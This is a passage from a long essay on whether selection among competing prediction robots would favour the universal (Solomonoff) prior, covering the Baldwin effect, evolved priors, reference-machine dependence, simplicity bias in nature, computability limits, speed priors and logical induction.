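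*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) summarizes the simulation and reports that the wrong genes disappeared within about 20 generations. That makes about 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so that a blind search would need, but those organisms could have made up to 20 million guesses between them. As Hinton and Nowlan explained, the benefit arises because making a guess takes far fewer resources than producing a whole organism.

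The behaviour did not become inborn in the simulation, as about 45% of the genes were still open when the changes levelled off. Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that selection hardly favours closing the last few, because an organism can set them in a few tries. By Harvey's figures, one open connection reduces expected fitness only from 20 to 19.96. When he ran the model 20 times for 500 generations, between 6% and 20% of the genes remained open. In all but one run, at least one gene was open in every organism, so selection could no longer close it. Harvey traced this to chance. The first successful organism's genes spread very quickly, including those that happened to be open, and genetic drift then fixed some of the open ones.

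In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) argued that the original simulation showed only the unsurprising result that selection favours learning. They ran the model many more times and followed each run until the fully inborn solution had either taken over or become impossible. It took over in 16.7% of runs with learning, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimated the chance without learning at roughly one in ten million. Learning helped populations reach the inborn solution, but no trace of it remained in those where that solution took over. When learning was very easy, the inborn solution took over less often, because organisms that had to learn did almost as well.

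In actual evolution, which Dai compares with his contest, a lineage that keeps partial successes can reach a specialist's built-in knowledge with far fewer individuals than random draws would take. Evolution therefore removes the scarcity of specialists that protects the general learners in Dai's experiment. Their remaining protections are weak selection against learning that is already quick, and change of the kind Stephens described. Hinton and Nowlan distinguished these two protections, since the Baldwin effect concerns predictable parts of the environment, while the usual argument for learning concerns unpredictable parts.

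### Priors that fit the ancestral environment

Even a specialist may have to learn. Suppose a lamp is set at random each morning either to stay on all day, with probability 0.7, or to alternate between on and off, with probability 0.3. A complete description of this environment includes the two probabilities but not tomorrow's pattern. A robot with that description built in starts each day with a prior of 70% and 30%, and updates it by Bayes' rule when it looks at the lamp. It is a Bayesian reasoner, as Dai predicted, but its prior matches the actual frequencies and gives no weight to any third pattern.

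This suggests a rival explanation of where priors come from. Natural selection kept whatever expectations worked in the parts of one universe that our ancestors had to deal with, without testing those expectations in all computable environments. On this view, a prior need not come from a general formula, and there is no reason to expect it to be the universal distribution.

Biologists who model development already use "prior" in this way. In Frankenhuis and Walasek's models, a prior is an adaptation to the range of environments a lineage has experienced, and need not represent anything the organism knows. If a species has always lived among predators, its members may develop defences by default unless they get strong evidence that their surroundings are safe.

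*Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* describes some evidence from human vision as well. In one experiment, people compared the orientations of blurry or otherwise uncertain images, and their judgments were biased towards the horizontal and the vertical. The researchers then measured the orientations of edges in a collection of photographs and found that horizontal and vertical edges were the most common, to a degree that matched the participants' prior. This match is evidence that people's expectations fit their surroundings, but it doesn't settle whether those expectations evolved or were learned, since a general learner who grew up among the same edges would come to expect them too.

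The rival answer explains why animals are good at some kinds of learning and poor at others, and it requires neither an astronomical number of robots nor an uncomputable ideal. It also allows for broad learning wherever ancestors met enough variety. Like Dai's account, it needs a universe regular enough for some learning procedure to work and for selection to find that procedure.

An inborn prior matters because no real creature can consider every hypothesis, and it is in Carla's position towards the ones it cannot imagine. The prior hardly matters in cases like Anna and Ben's coin, where a few observations would overwhelm any reasonable one.

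Critics also ask why people disagree deeply about politics and religion if they inherited their priors from a common evolutionary past. This objection is less serious, because many of those disagreements are about values, and selection may have favoured some variety.

A more serious difficulty is that survival tests only beliefs that make a practical difference. People who thought that water was an element drank it and lived. People who blamed fevers on the smell of marshes kept away from marshes, and so from the mosquitoes. Selection for useful expectations therefore doesn't explain how anyone found out what water is or what causes malaria. Dai's account does somewhat better, because a robot with the universal distribution considers every computable explanation and would favour a better one once new experiments distinguished it from the others. But his contest, like survival, cannot distinguish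 between two theories that give the same probabilities to everything the robots observe.

The two answers differ most about environments that no ancestor encountered. A robot with an inherited prior could keep 1/1024 of its weight on the universal distribution and the rest on what its ancestors learned. In familiar environments, it would lose no more than 0.0014 bits in total compared with using the inherited prior alone. In unfamiliar ones, it would lose at most about ten bits more than a general learner.

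Including the protection in a robot's prior therefore barely worsens its predictions, but the program that provides it is longer and uses more resources. With the earlier numbers, adding general learning to a specialist takes about 40 more bits, which makes such robots about a trillion times rarer. If running it also uses up 1% of the robot's resources each round, and an unprotected robot loses 100 bits more than a protected one at each surprise, the benefit outweighs the resources used only when surprises come more often than about once in 6,900 rounds. Selection therefore cannot favour protection against a kind of surprise that never occurred.

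Humans have learned chess and quantum mechanics, which their distant ancestors never encountered, so whatever prior they inherited must be fairly broad. But many priors besides the universal distribution are broad enough for that.

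## Why the simplest prior, and simplest in which language

Dai expected the surviving robots to have the universal distribution, rather than some other broad prior, because he thought it was the simplest prior that gives the actual environment a significant probability. Whether he was right depends on how much probability a simple prior can give that environment, and on the language used to measure simplicity.

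### Short priors and priors that favour simplicity

A prior favours simplicity if it gives more weight to simple hypotheses. A prior is short if a short program can define it. The universal distribution arguably has both properties, but a prior can have one without the other.

For example, a few instructions can define the prior on which every sequence of 0s and 1s is equally likely. Someone who holds it thinks the lamp has a 50% chance of being on at the next check, even if it has been on a million times in a row. The program for this prior is very short, but the prior doesn't favour simple hypotheses at all. Ben might take the universal distribution and adjust the weights of ten thousand hypotheses up or down by amounts chosen by dice rolls. His prior still favours simplicity overall, but its program has to store all ten thousand adjustments.

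Dai's argument moves from shortness to favouring simplicity, and a theorem supports part of that step. According to an abstract posted to the Everything List as *on formally describable universes and measures*, Schmidhuber proved several "Occam's razor theorems", including one that any describable prior must give low probability to universes without short descriptions.

If a prior has a short program and gives a universe a probability of 1/1000 or more, that universe has a short description too. At most a thousand universes can have a probability that high, since probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Given the prior, a number from 1 to 1,000 is therefore enough to identify any one of them, and that number takes about ten bits. The program for the prior and those ten bits together describe the universe.

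The theorem limits how much weight complex hypotheses can get, but it doesn't guarantee simple ones any weight. For example, the prior that makes all sequences equally likely satisfies the theorem by giving every infinite sequence a probability of zero.

### How much probability a short prior can give

The same counting limits what "significant probability" can mean. Suppose it means at least one in a thousand, and the environment's shortest description takes 200 bits. The prior's program and about ten more bits would together describe the environment, so the program must be at least about 190 bits long, leaving aside a small overhead. A robot with such a prior has nearly the whole environment built in. A prior with a 50-bit program can give this environment a probability of at most about 2^-150, and the universal distribution gives it about 2^-200.

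Therefore, for a robot that starts without a description of its environment, a probability can only be significant if it is close to 2^-K, up to a factor that depends on the length of the robot's program.

The lamp that repeats an arbitrary cycle of 180 ons and offs shows how priors compare. Its shortest description takes about 200 bits. One of the priors below covers only repeating cycles and gives those of n steps a total probability of 1/(n(n+1)), split equally among them. The program lengths are illustrative assumptions.

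| Prior | Length of its program | Probability of the lamp's first 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence equally likely | 5 bits | 2^-10,000 |
| Repeating cycles only | 35 bits | about 2^-195 |
| Universal distribution | 50 bits | about 2^-200 |
| Certain of the actual sequence | 210 bits | 1 |

For this lamp, the prior over cycles has a shorter program than the universal distribution and gives the lamp a higher probability, so the universal distribution isn't the simplest prior that gives the environment a significant probability. If the lamp never repeated itself, the prior over cycles would do little better than guessing.

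The case for the universal distribution is stronger if a prior has to cover every computable environment. A robot's computer is already a universal machine, so the robot can draw a hypothesis from the universal distribution just by running a program generated by coin flips. To make predictions, it must also weigh all such programs against what it has seen. This takes more instructions, and the robot can do it only approximately. But any other prior that covers the same environments needs similar machinery, so its program can be shorter only if its rule for assigning weights is shorter. It is hard to think of a shorter rule than flipping coins, though Dai doesn't prove that there isn't one.

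### Convergence without simplicity

Many priors qualify if a significant probability only has to be above zero. A commenter on the online dialogue *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* pointed out that the programs' weights only have to add up to 1. Some long programs could have more weight than some short ones, and the predictions would still converge on the truth.

This follows from dominance, which holds whatever rule produced the weights. If Ben assigns a weight of only 2^-1000 to the hypothesis that a lamp is always on, he may lose up to a thousand bits, but he will still learn that it is always on.

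The commenter allowed that a weak preference for simplicity is unavoidable when there are infinitely many programs, an argument they had learned from a note by Shalizi. At most a thousand programs can have a weight of 1/1000 or more, so beyond some length every program has less than that. The same holds for any other threshold. But that length might be a billion bits, and up to that point a prior could give longer programs more weight than shorter ones. The argument is therefore no reason to favour a 20-bit hypothesis over a 200-bit one.

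The commenter then imagined a finite universe that could never run a program longer than some limit. With finitely many programs, one could weight them all equally, or even favour the longest, and prediction would work as before. Another participant accepted that Occam's razor would not apply in such a universe. The commenter found this absurd, because the case for preferring simple theories would then depend on whether space is discrete at the smallest scales, a question that makes no practical difference to how anyone should think.

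One reply is that equal weights on programs already favour simple behaviour. Suppose all strings of 30 bits are equally likely as programs, and a ten-bit program keeps the lamp on forever. The machine stops reading after those ten bits, so all 2^20 strings that begin with them produce the same behaviour. "Always on" therefore has a probability of 1/1024, while a behaviour that only one string produces has a probability of about one in a billion. To remove this preference, a robot would have to count each behaviour only once. It would need extra instructions to work out which programs always behave alike, and no program can do that in every case.

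This reply supplies much of the connection Dai needs. The shortest way to build a broad prior is probably to run random programs, and a prior built that way automatically favours simple hypotheses.

How much a robot loses before it converges also matters. Another comment on the dialogue describes the universal prior as essentially giving weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to a list of programs in order of length. A prior with those weights would converge, but would penalise complexity far more than the universal distribution does. If the true program is the millionth on the list, its weight is 2^-1,000,000, and a robot could lose a million bits before learning it. A robot that gives the i-th program a weight of 1/(i(i+1)) would lose at most about 40 bits. One using the universal distribution would lose at most about 30, because a number around a million takes 20 bits to write and a few more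 to mark where it ends.

Under proportional growth, a difference of a million bits would be fatal. Competition therefore removes many of the priors that the convergence theorem allows. But a robot whose prior happened to rank the true program first would do even better than one using the universal distribution, however long that program was.

These replies also don't establish that simple hypotheses are more often true. A robot could benefit from simple hypotheses merely because they take up less memory. The dialogue quotes a 1999 paper in which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos separated two versions of Occam's razor. He accepted that if two models predict new data equally well, the simpler one is preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. He rejected the claim that if two models fit past data equally well, the simpler one is likely to predict new data better.

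### Coin flips and the robots' language

Claims about what most of the robots' random programs do are empty until someone specifies the distribution the programs are drawn from, because any such claim is true under some distribution. For instance, a designer could choose a distribution that produces a general learner 99% of the time.

Short programs are common because the coin flips are fair. Suppose the coin instead lands on 0 nine times out of ten. A particular 20-bit program with ten 1s comes up about once in 29 billion draws, while a 40-bit program of all 0s comes up more than once in a hundred. Programs with few 1s are now the common ones, whether they are long or short.

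Even with a fair coin, the choice of language determines which programs are short. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Suppose a million coin tosses produce a string s. An ordinary universal machine will almost certainly have no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. But one can build a rigged machine that prints s if its input is 0. If the input begins with a 1, the rigged machine removes the 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. It can still run every program, so it is universal too, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

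A designer could rig the robots' language in the same way. If a 0 at the start of a program called up a complete specialist for the actual environment, half of all the robots would be specialists. They would be general learners if the 0 called up a general learner instead. In a population of ordinary size, the choice of language could settle in advance which kind of robot wins.

Competition doesn't correct for this. Suppose some robots' programs include a 30-bit interpreter for another language, B, and these robots measure the length of their hypotheses in B. They are 2^30 times as rare as general learners that use the robots' native language. By the invariance theorem, the environment's description can be at most 30 bits shorter in B. The robots that use B can therefore lose at most 30 bits less, which makes each of them at most 2^30 times as rich. Their combined wealth can equal that of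 the native-language learners but can't exceed it.

So the thought experiment builds the choice of reference machine into its set-up. Dai could answer that his robots never have to choose a language, because their language is a fact about how someone built them. For living things, it would be a fact about the chemistry that turns genes into bodies. That fact would explain why a survivor finds some hypotheses simpler than others. But robots built with another language would find different hypotheses simple, and nothing in the contest makes either language the right one.

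### Müller's search for a neutral machine

Müller tried to find weights for the machines themselves, so that nobody would have to pick one. He started from his example, in which the rigged machine behaves like the ordinary one as soon as it reads a 1, but the ordinary machine can imitate the rigged one only if its input supplies the million bits of s. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general those that are hard to imitate.

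Müller turned this idea into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads coin flips one at a time. After each bit, the machine treats the rest of its input exactly as some machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If one of the two possible bits would lead to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other. Müller hoped that, wherever the walk started, it would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run. He could then average the machines' probabilities for a string, using these shares as weights, and the result would not depend on the choice of machine.

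Müller proved that there are no such shares by constructing an endless series of universal machines, which he compares to a computer virus. The walk goes from the first machine to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, from the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. It leaves the series only if it gets a run of zeros, and the run required is one zero longer at each machine. The product 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ... is about 0.29, so a walk that enters at the first machine has at least a 29% chance of never coming back. As a result, every machine's long-run share is zero.

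Another of his proofs gives a clearer reason for the failure. Suppose the 0s and 1s in every machine's output are swapped. This doesn't affect how easily the machines imitate each other, so the weights would have to make each string and its swapped version equally probable. The same is true of any other reversible renaming of outputs that a program can carry out. Such renamings can turn one string into infinitely many others, which would all need the same probability. Infinitely many equal probabilities would add up to more than 1 unless they were all zero.

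The method does work for some restricted sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set reverts to a fixed machine whenever a chosen word appears in its input. If the word is five bits long, the fixed machine's share is at least 1/32. But the shares depend on the choice of word and of fixed machine, and renaming the outputs of the whole set produces another set that we have just as much reason to call the natural one.

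Müller illustrates the problem with a box of gas. To measure the complexity of the gas's state, someone has to write it down, perhaps listing the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Different formats can give different complexities, and each format is a renaming of the others.

The sensors on Dai's robots raise the same difficulty. Suppose a sensor reports "on" as 1 for the first thousand checks and as 0 after that, and reports "off" the opposite way. A lamp that is always on then produces a thousand 1s followed by 0s. A lamp that goes off permanently after a thousand checks produces only 1s, so the robot finds that lamp simpler.

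Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own approach, but the argument from renaming applies to any method that treats machines alike when they differ only in how they name their outputs. Preferring machines that are easy to build from a few physical parts would break the symmetry, but it would use knowledge of physics to choose a prior that was supposed to come before such knowledge.

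### Standish's observers

Russell Standish, another member of the Everything List, derived a preference for simplicity by replacing the reference machine with an observer. He did this in "Why Occam's Razor", a paper in which he also tried to derive quantum mechanics. In June 2005, some weeks before Dai described his robots, Finney (2005) went through the paper's opening argument line by line in *Questions on Russell's "Why Occam" paper*.

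Standish begins with all infinite strings of bits, which he calls descriptions, and treats none of them as more likely than any other. An observer reads a string from the beginning and gives it a meaning. If three bits are enough to settle the meaning, all strings that begin with those three bits share it, and they make up 1/8 of the total. A meaning that takes 20 bits to settle belongs to only about a millionth of the strings. For an observer O, the probability of a meaning s is

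P_O(s) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all beginnings p that O reads as s.

This has the same form as the universal distribution, and minus its base-2 logarithm is the complexity of the meaning for that observer.

Finney found Standish's argument hard to follow. Schmidhuber also starts from equally likely strings, so Finney asked how the two approaches differ. He suggested that Schmidhuber runs the strings as programs, whereas Standish treats them as raw data. He couldn't tell whether observers read the descriptions or live inside them. He also asked whether every string has a point after which further bits make no difference, and what happens if an observer gives a string one meaning but changes it after reading another bit. These questions affect the mathematics, because the sum would not converge if it counted every extension of a string separately.

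Standish's derivation doesn't need competition or a population, but the resulting simplicity is relative to the observer. An observer rigged like Müller's machine could give half of all strings the same meaning, chosen by its designer. We therefore need a further reason to expect observers that aren't rigged. A contest like Dai's might provide part of that reason, since a robot that treated half of all possible inputs as the same thing would usually forecast badly.

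### Simple outputs in nature

A rigged machine is possible in theory, but the processes that turn random inputs into outputs in nature may seldom resemble one. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, tested this on several systems, including one that biologists use to study how genes determine form. For a random input, they expected the probability of an output x to obey the approximate limit

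P(x) ≤ 2^(-a × C(x) - b),

where C(x) is an estimate of the output's Kolmogorov complexity from a standard method of data compression, and a and b are constants for each system. The constant a is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the highest complexity among them. For example, if there are 2^20 outputs and the most complex scores 40, a is 0.5. With b at zero, an output that scores 10 can have a probability of up to 1/32, but one that scores 30 can have at most 1/32,768.

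The limit comes from another counting argument. Anyone who knows the rule that turns inputs into outputs can list every output with its probability, then give short codes to the likely ones. An output with a probability of 1/1024 gets a code of about 11 bits. Likely outputs therefore have short descriptions, as long as the rule is simple. Dingle and colleagues also required the rule to be nonlinear and to have many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. It also could not produce many strings like the digits of pi, which have short programs but which a compression method treats as random.

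One of their tests used RNA, a chain molecule that folds when some of its units bond with others. The inputs were sequences of 55 units, of which there are about 10^33, and a standard program calculated how each sampled sequence would fold. Fewer than 0.1% of the possible folds accounted for half of the sequences, and the limit fitted the results well. The researchers found the same pattern in three other models. Half of the inputs produced 2% of the outputs in a model of the body's daily rhythm with 15 adjustable parameters, 0.6% in a model of financial trading, and 3% in a model of plant growth.

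They then compared two rules based on 32-by-32 matrices, one random and one with a simpler structure. Under both rules, more than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but only the rule with the simpler matrix favoured simple outputs. The random matrix takes so much information to specify that it can make complex outputs common, much as Müller's rigged machine does.

These results suggest that the choice of language may matter less in practice than in theory. Nobody designed the compression method for RNA, yet it gave a good idea of which folds would be common. The agreement is rough, however. In the daily rhythm model, most outputs from random inputs were within a factor of ten or a hundred of the limit, an error of three to seven bits, whereas an interpreter between two languages can take hundreds of bits. The outputs were also shapes and curves, which don't learn.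 For Dai's argument to work, a general learner would have to be among the simple outputs too.

The limit is also only an upper limit, so simple outputs can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are that simple, so these outputs together have little probability. The tests of this result covered only small systems, such as RNA sequences of 15 units. And even where each complex output is rare, there may be so many of them that a random input usually produces one.

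Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to evolution in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, a response to comments on that paper, they summarised their claim that the variation that arises is strongly biased towards forms with simple descriptions. For example, a symmetrical cluster of proteins takes less information to specify than an irregular one, so random mutations are more likely to produce it, even if symmetry has no advantage for survival.

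It is less clear how far this bias extends to whole bodies. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found it in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins created as a simplified model of how bodies develop. But the paper expected clear evidence from real development to be harder to find, because development is less tractable than RNA folding and there are fewer data. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers have yet to determine which systems have the bias.

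A bias towards simple variation could also make evolution faster. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, compared simulations in which all mutations were equally likely with simulations in which simpler ones were more likely. Evolution reached its targets sooner when simpler mutations were more likely, both in grids of 0s and 1s and in some small biological examples. If real mutations have a similar bias, it could also make actual evolution more efficient than Dai's contest, though only in finding things that are simple in the language of its own chemistry.

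## Survivors with limited computation in a world of rivals

Dai gave his robots a lot of computing power, but only a finite amount, and no program can make exact predictions with the universal distribution. The calculations about general learners assumed that the learners could. A real robot has to use an approximation, and some of its rivals may have enough computing power to find where the approximation fails.

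### A sequence for every predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents it as a conflict between two conditions. A universal method of prediction should eventually learn every pattern that a program can generate, and a program should be able to carry the method out. Putnam showed that no method meets both.

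Take any predictor that a program can run, and use it to build a sequence:

1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the next symbol is a 1.
2. If the answer is below 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
3. Show the predictor the sequence so far and go back to step 1.

The predictor never gives the actual symbol a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern. Yet a program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of what it predicts.

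Suppose Ben's robot watches a lamp and estimates the chance that it will be on next by adding one to the number of times it has been on and dividing by the number of checks plus two. The first estimate is 1/2, so the recipe turns the lamp off. The next estimate is 1/3, so the lamp goes on. The estimates continue with 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and the lamp alternates forever. A robot that also considered alternating lamps would soon learn this pattern, but the recipe applied to that robot would produce a different sequence that defeats it.

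A robot that could escape this argument by using a mixture of all computable predictors would never fall more than a fixed factor behind any rival in forecasting, whatever the world was like. Sterkenburg explains that, by dominance, the mixture never loses more than a fixed number of bits relative to any one of those predictors, even on sequences that no program could generate. This guarantee covers all of the robot's rivals because they are programs. But no program can compute the mixture, so no robot can use it.

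### How long a general learner has to be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) used Putnam's recipe to measure how long a good predictor has to be. He counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The recipe adds a few instructions to a predictor to make a program for a sequence that the predictor gets wrong every time. For every 50-bit predictor, such a sequence therefore has a program only slightly longer than 50 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 200 bits must then be at least 200 bits long, give or take a constant.

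This undermines the earlier comparison with specialists, which assumed that a general learner with a 50-bit program could learn any 200-bit environment. No computable learner that short can. A computable learner that could would be about as rare as a specialist with the environment built in, and it would still lose resources while it learned.

Legg showed that such predictors exist and need only a little more than 200 bits. His example stores the number of programs of up to 200 bits that print forever. At each step it runs all the programs of up to 200 bits in parallel until that many have printed enough symbols, so it never waits for a program that has stalled. It then predicts from one whose output matches the observations. The stored number takes up most of the predictor's length, and a robot could not learn that number by watching a lamp.

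This need not defeat Dai's argument, because the sequences that require a long predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. After n observations, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts from the first one that matches them. So a general learner can have a short program if its environment can be computed within this loose time limit.

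However, the short predictor takes a very long time to run. Its 20th prediction takes about 4 trillion steps and its 200th about 10^121. It doesn't try a 200-bit program until it has made 200 observations. Legg's result therefore means that the robots need either long programs, which coin flips rarely produce, or short ones that take too long to run.

Legg also proved that beyond some level of complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns all the sequences up to that level. A robot can win a contest without anyone proving that it predicts well, so a large enough crowd of robots could contain a predictor that no mathematician could identify. But a particular program of 1,000 bits turns up only about once in 10^301 random draws.

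Limited computation also affects how confident a Bayesian can become. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* shows that if some program can learn to predict every sequence in a set, a computable Bayesian can too. This helps Dai, because being Bayesian doesn't restrict what a robot can learn. But the paper also shows that powerful computable Bayesians cannot, in general, use priors that include everything relevant they know, or become highly confident in their predictions however much they observe. Under proportional growth, a robot whose confidence in the right answers levelled off at 99% would fall further behind a specialist every round, just like one that kept using 1% of its resources to check alternatives.

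### Hypotheses that take time

A robot with limited time has to decide how long to run each program. Leonid Levin found a general method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the combination of a lock. He recalls that he found it through Kolmogorov's and Solomonoff's work on complexity, when he noticed that similar constructions gave an algorithm, optimal up to a constant factor, for any search problem.

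*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the procedure, now called Levin search. It starts with a small time limit T and gives each program a fraction of T equal to its prior probability. If no program finds a correct answer, the search doubles T and tries again. If fair coin flips set the prior, a 10-bit program gets 1/1024 of T and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. If some 20-bit program can open the lock in a thousand steps, the search finds it when T is about a billion, after a few billion steps in total. Finding a 50-bit program that works equally fast takes more than 10^18 steps.

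This factor depends on the program's length but not on the size of the lock, which is why Levin could call the method optimal. The 2025 paper *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* develops the same idea. It argues that the difficulty with such tasks is speed rather than accuracy, since an exhaustive search will find the answer given enough time.

Schmidhuber's speed prior brings running time into the prior itself. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied his version and a variant with a simpler formula:

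S(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) / t(p, x) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time therefore lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Suppose a 20-bit program takes 2^40 steps to print the observations and a 45-bit program takes 2^10. The universal distribution favours the 20-bit program by 2^25 to one, or about 34 million to one. The variant favours the 45-bit program by 32 to one.

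A robot loses little by using this variant in a world that is quick to compute. If a 200-bit program generates the observations and takes n^2 steps to print the first n, the robot's total log loss is at most 200 + 2 log2(n) bits. This limit is about 240 bits after a million observations and 260 after a billion, compared with about 200 for the universal distribution. If the program takes 2^n steps, the limit rises by one bit with every observation, so the robot is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

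Unlike the universal distribution, both speed priors are computable, but Filan and colleagues proved that no program can compute either of them in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. If a program could, Putnam's recipe would generate, also in polynomial time, a sequence that the prior kept predicting wrongly. But both priors make few errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues also showed that Schmidhuber's version can be computed in exponential time and the variant in doubly exponential time. On sequences that are easy to generate, Schmidhuber's version takes only polynomial time, but nobody has shown that it predicts well in a world with real randomness.

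Even if running programs uses up resources, selection may not favour a speed prior over the universal distribution, because resource use and the speed prior penalize slow hypotheses differently. Suppose every trillion steps uses up 1% of a robot's resources. A hypothesis that takes a billion steps a round then uses up only a thousandth of 1%, while one that takes a hundred trillion uses up everything. The speed prior penalizes the first by about 30 bits and the second by only about 17 more. If a slow hypothesis improves the robot's forecasts by one bit a round, it is worth running as long as it uses up less than half of the robot's resources, which allows up to 50 trillion steps a round.

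The resources that computation uses therefore act more like a time limit than a gradual penalty. This favours robots that ignore programs that don't finish in time and use something like the universal distribution over the rest. Filan and colleagues describe such a predictor, devised by Vladimir Vovk, which runs in polynomial time and learns anything simple and fast enough to fall within limits chosen in advance. The variant speed prior learns any environment whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, without needing such limits.

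A robot might still behave as if it had a speed prior because of the order in which it searches. In Levin search, a program of L bits that needs t steps finishes when T reaches about t × 2^L, so programs finish in order of L + log2(t), the same penalty as in Filan and colleagues' variant. Such a robot would consider short, fast hypotheses first and might never reach the others, but that wouldn't mean it thought slow worlds were improbable. Schmidhuber thinks they are, because he assumes that whatever computes the universe also has limited resources. The contest limits only the robots' computers, so it gives them no evidence for his assumption.

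### Approximations that never agree

Defenders of the universal distribution appeal to convergence to answer the objection about reference machines, and to approximation to answer the objection that nobody can compute the distribution. Neth argues that they can't rely on both answers at once.

By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence. Two computable approximations to the universal distribution may rule out different sequences, and then more evidence may not bring their predictions together. As a crude example, suppose Anna's robot gives all its weight to the hypothesis that a lamp behaves like a fair coin, while Ben's gives half to that hypothesis and half to "always off". If the lamp is off at the first ten checks, Ben's robot will give a probability of more than 99.9% to its being off at the next one, while Anna's will stay at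 50% however long the lamp remains off. Serious approximations would disagree only over much stranger sequences.

Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives some probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. A defender could accept only approximations that all rule out the same events. But those approximations would then all rule out some computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal distribution was supposed to avoid.

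The best reply is that an approximation is only a tool for calculation. Someone who uses 3.14 for pi doesn't believe that pi is exactly 3.14. Similarly, a reasoner could hold the universal distribution as its real prior and use a program to estimate what that prior implies. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if anyone could have an uncomputable prior, but doubts that a physical agent can, because such an agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable one.

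This reply helps Dai even less, because a contest selects robots only by what they do. Two robots that run the same approximation do equally well, whatever prior we say they are approximating. But the disagreement Neth describes also matters less among survivors than among philosophers looking for a universal method. If the contest has removed every robot that couldn't learn the actual environment, the rest will make similar forecasts there, though they may still disagree about environments they have never met.

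### Reasoning without logical omniscience

A robot also has to act before it has worked out everything its hypotheses imply, so it lacks the logical omniscience that Bayes' rule requires. A logically omniscient reasoner would assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to the claim that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. A robot with one second to answer would do better to say 10%, but standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because the digit follows from the definition of pi.

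Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for this kind of reasoning. They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays one dollar if its statement is true. Each day a deductive process proves a few more statements, and the market sets a price for every share, which serves as the statement's probability. The traders are polynomial-time programs that decide what to buy and sell. The market meets the standard if no such trader can exploit it by making unlimited profits while risking no more than a fixed amount.

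For example, suppose the market prices each claim of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents until someone calculates the digit. About a tenth of the known digits are 7s. If that pattern continues, a trader who sells one share in each claim makes 20 cents a share on average, and its profits grow without limit. To meet the standard, the market has to bring these prices down towards 10 cents before anyone calculates the digits. If there were a quick rule for picking out the 7s, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect the rule too.

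Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can run such a market. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader won't trade. It combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short account of the theory, describes it as a partial solution to the problem.

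The market resembles the population of forecasters whose joint forecast matched a Bayesian's, since no trader needs to work out all the consequences of its beliefs. Here, though, one program runs the whole market, so a single robot could reason this way. Dai's survivors could therefore approximate Bayesian reasoners in a precise sense without being logically omniscient. But the standard applies only in the long run. A million days of bad prices don't violate it, because a trader can make only a finite profit from them, but a robot that relied on those prices could starve in the meantime.

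### Rivals that can run the same programs

Putnam's recipe is a practical strategy in a contest, although it seems contrived when it controls a lamp. A rival with a copy of a robot's program and slightly more computing power than the robot can use the recipe to choose every move.

Suppose Anna's robot and Ben's play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and Anna's robot wins a unit of food from Ben's if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If each predicts the other's move and plays the best reply, Anna's robot has predicted correctly when the coins match, and Ben's has when they differ. Exactly one of them is right in every round, so they can't both learn to predict each other.

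The robots can't solve this problem by simulating each other. If Anna's robot simulates Ben's while Ben's simulates Anna's, neither simulation ever finishes. If each robot is limited to a million steps per move, neither can simulate all million of the other's steps and have any left to choose its own move.

The universal distribution itself would not have this trouble. If the environment is computable and every robot runs a program, a program could generate the whole contest, so the distribution gives each robot's observations a probability above zero. But that probability may be tiny, since it could take 100 million bits to describe a million rivals with unrelated 100-bit programs. And a robot that can only approximate the distribution may give its rivals zero probability.

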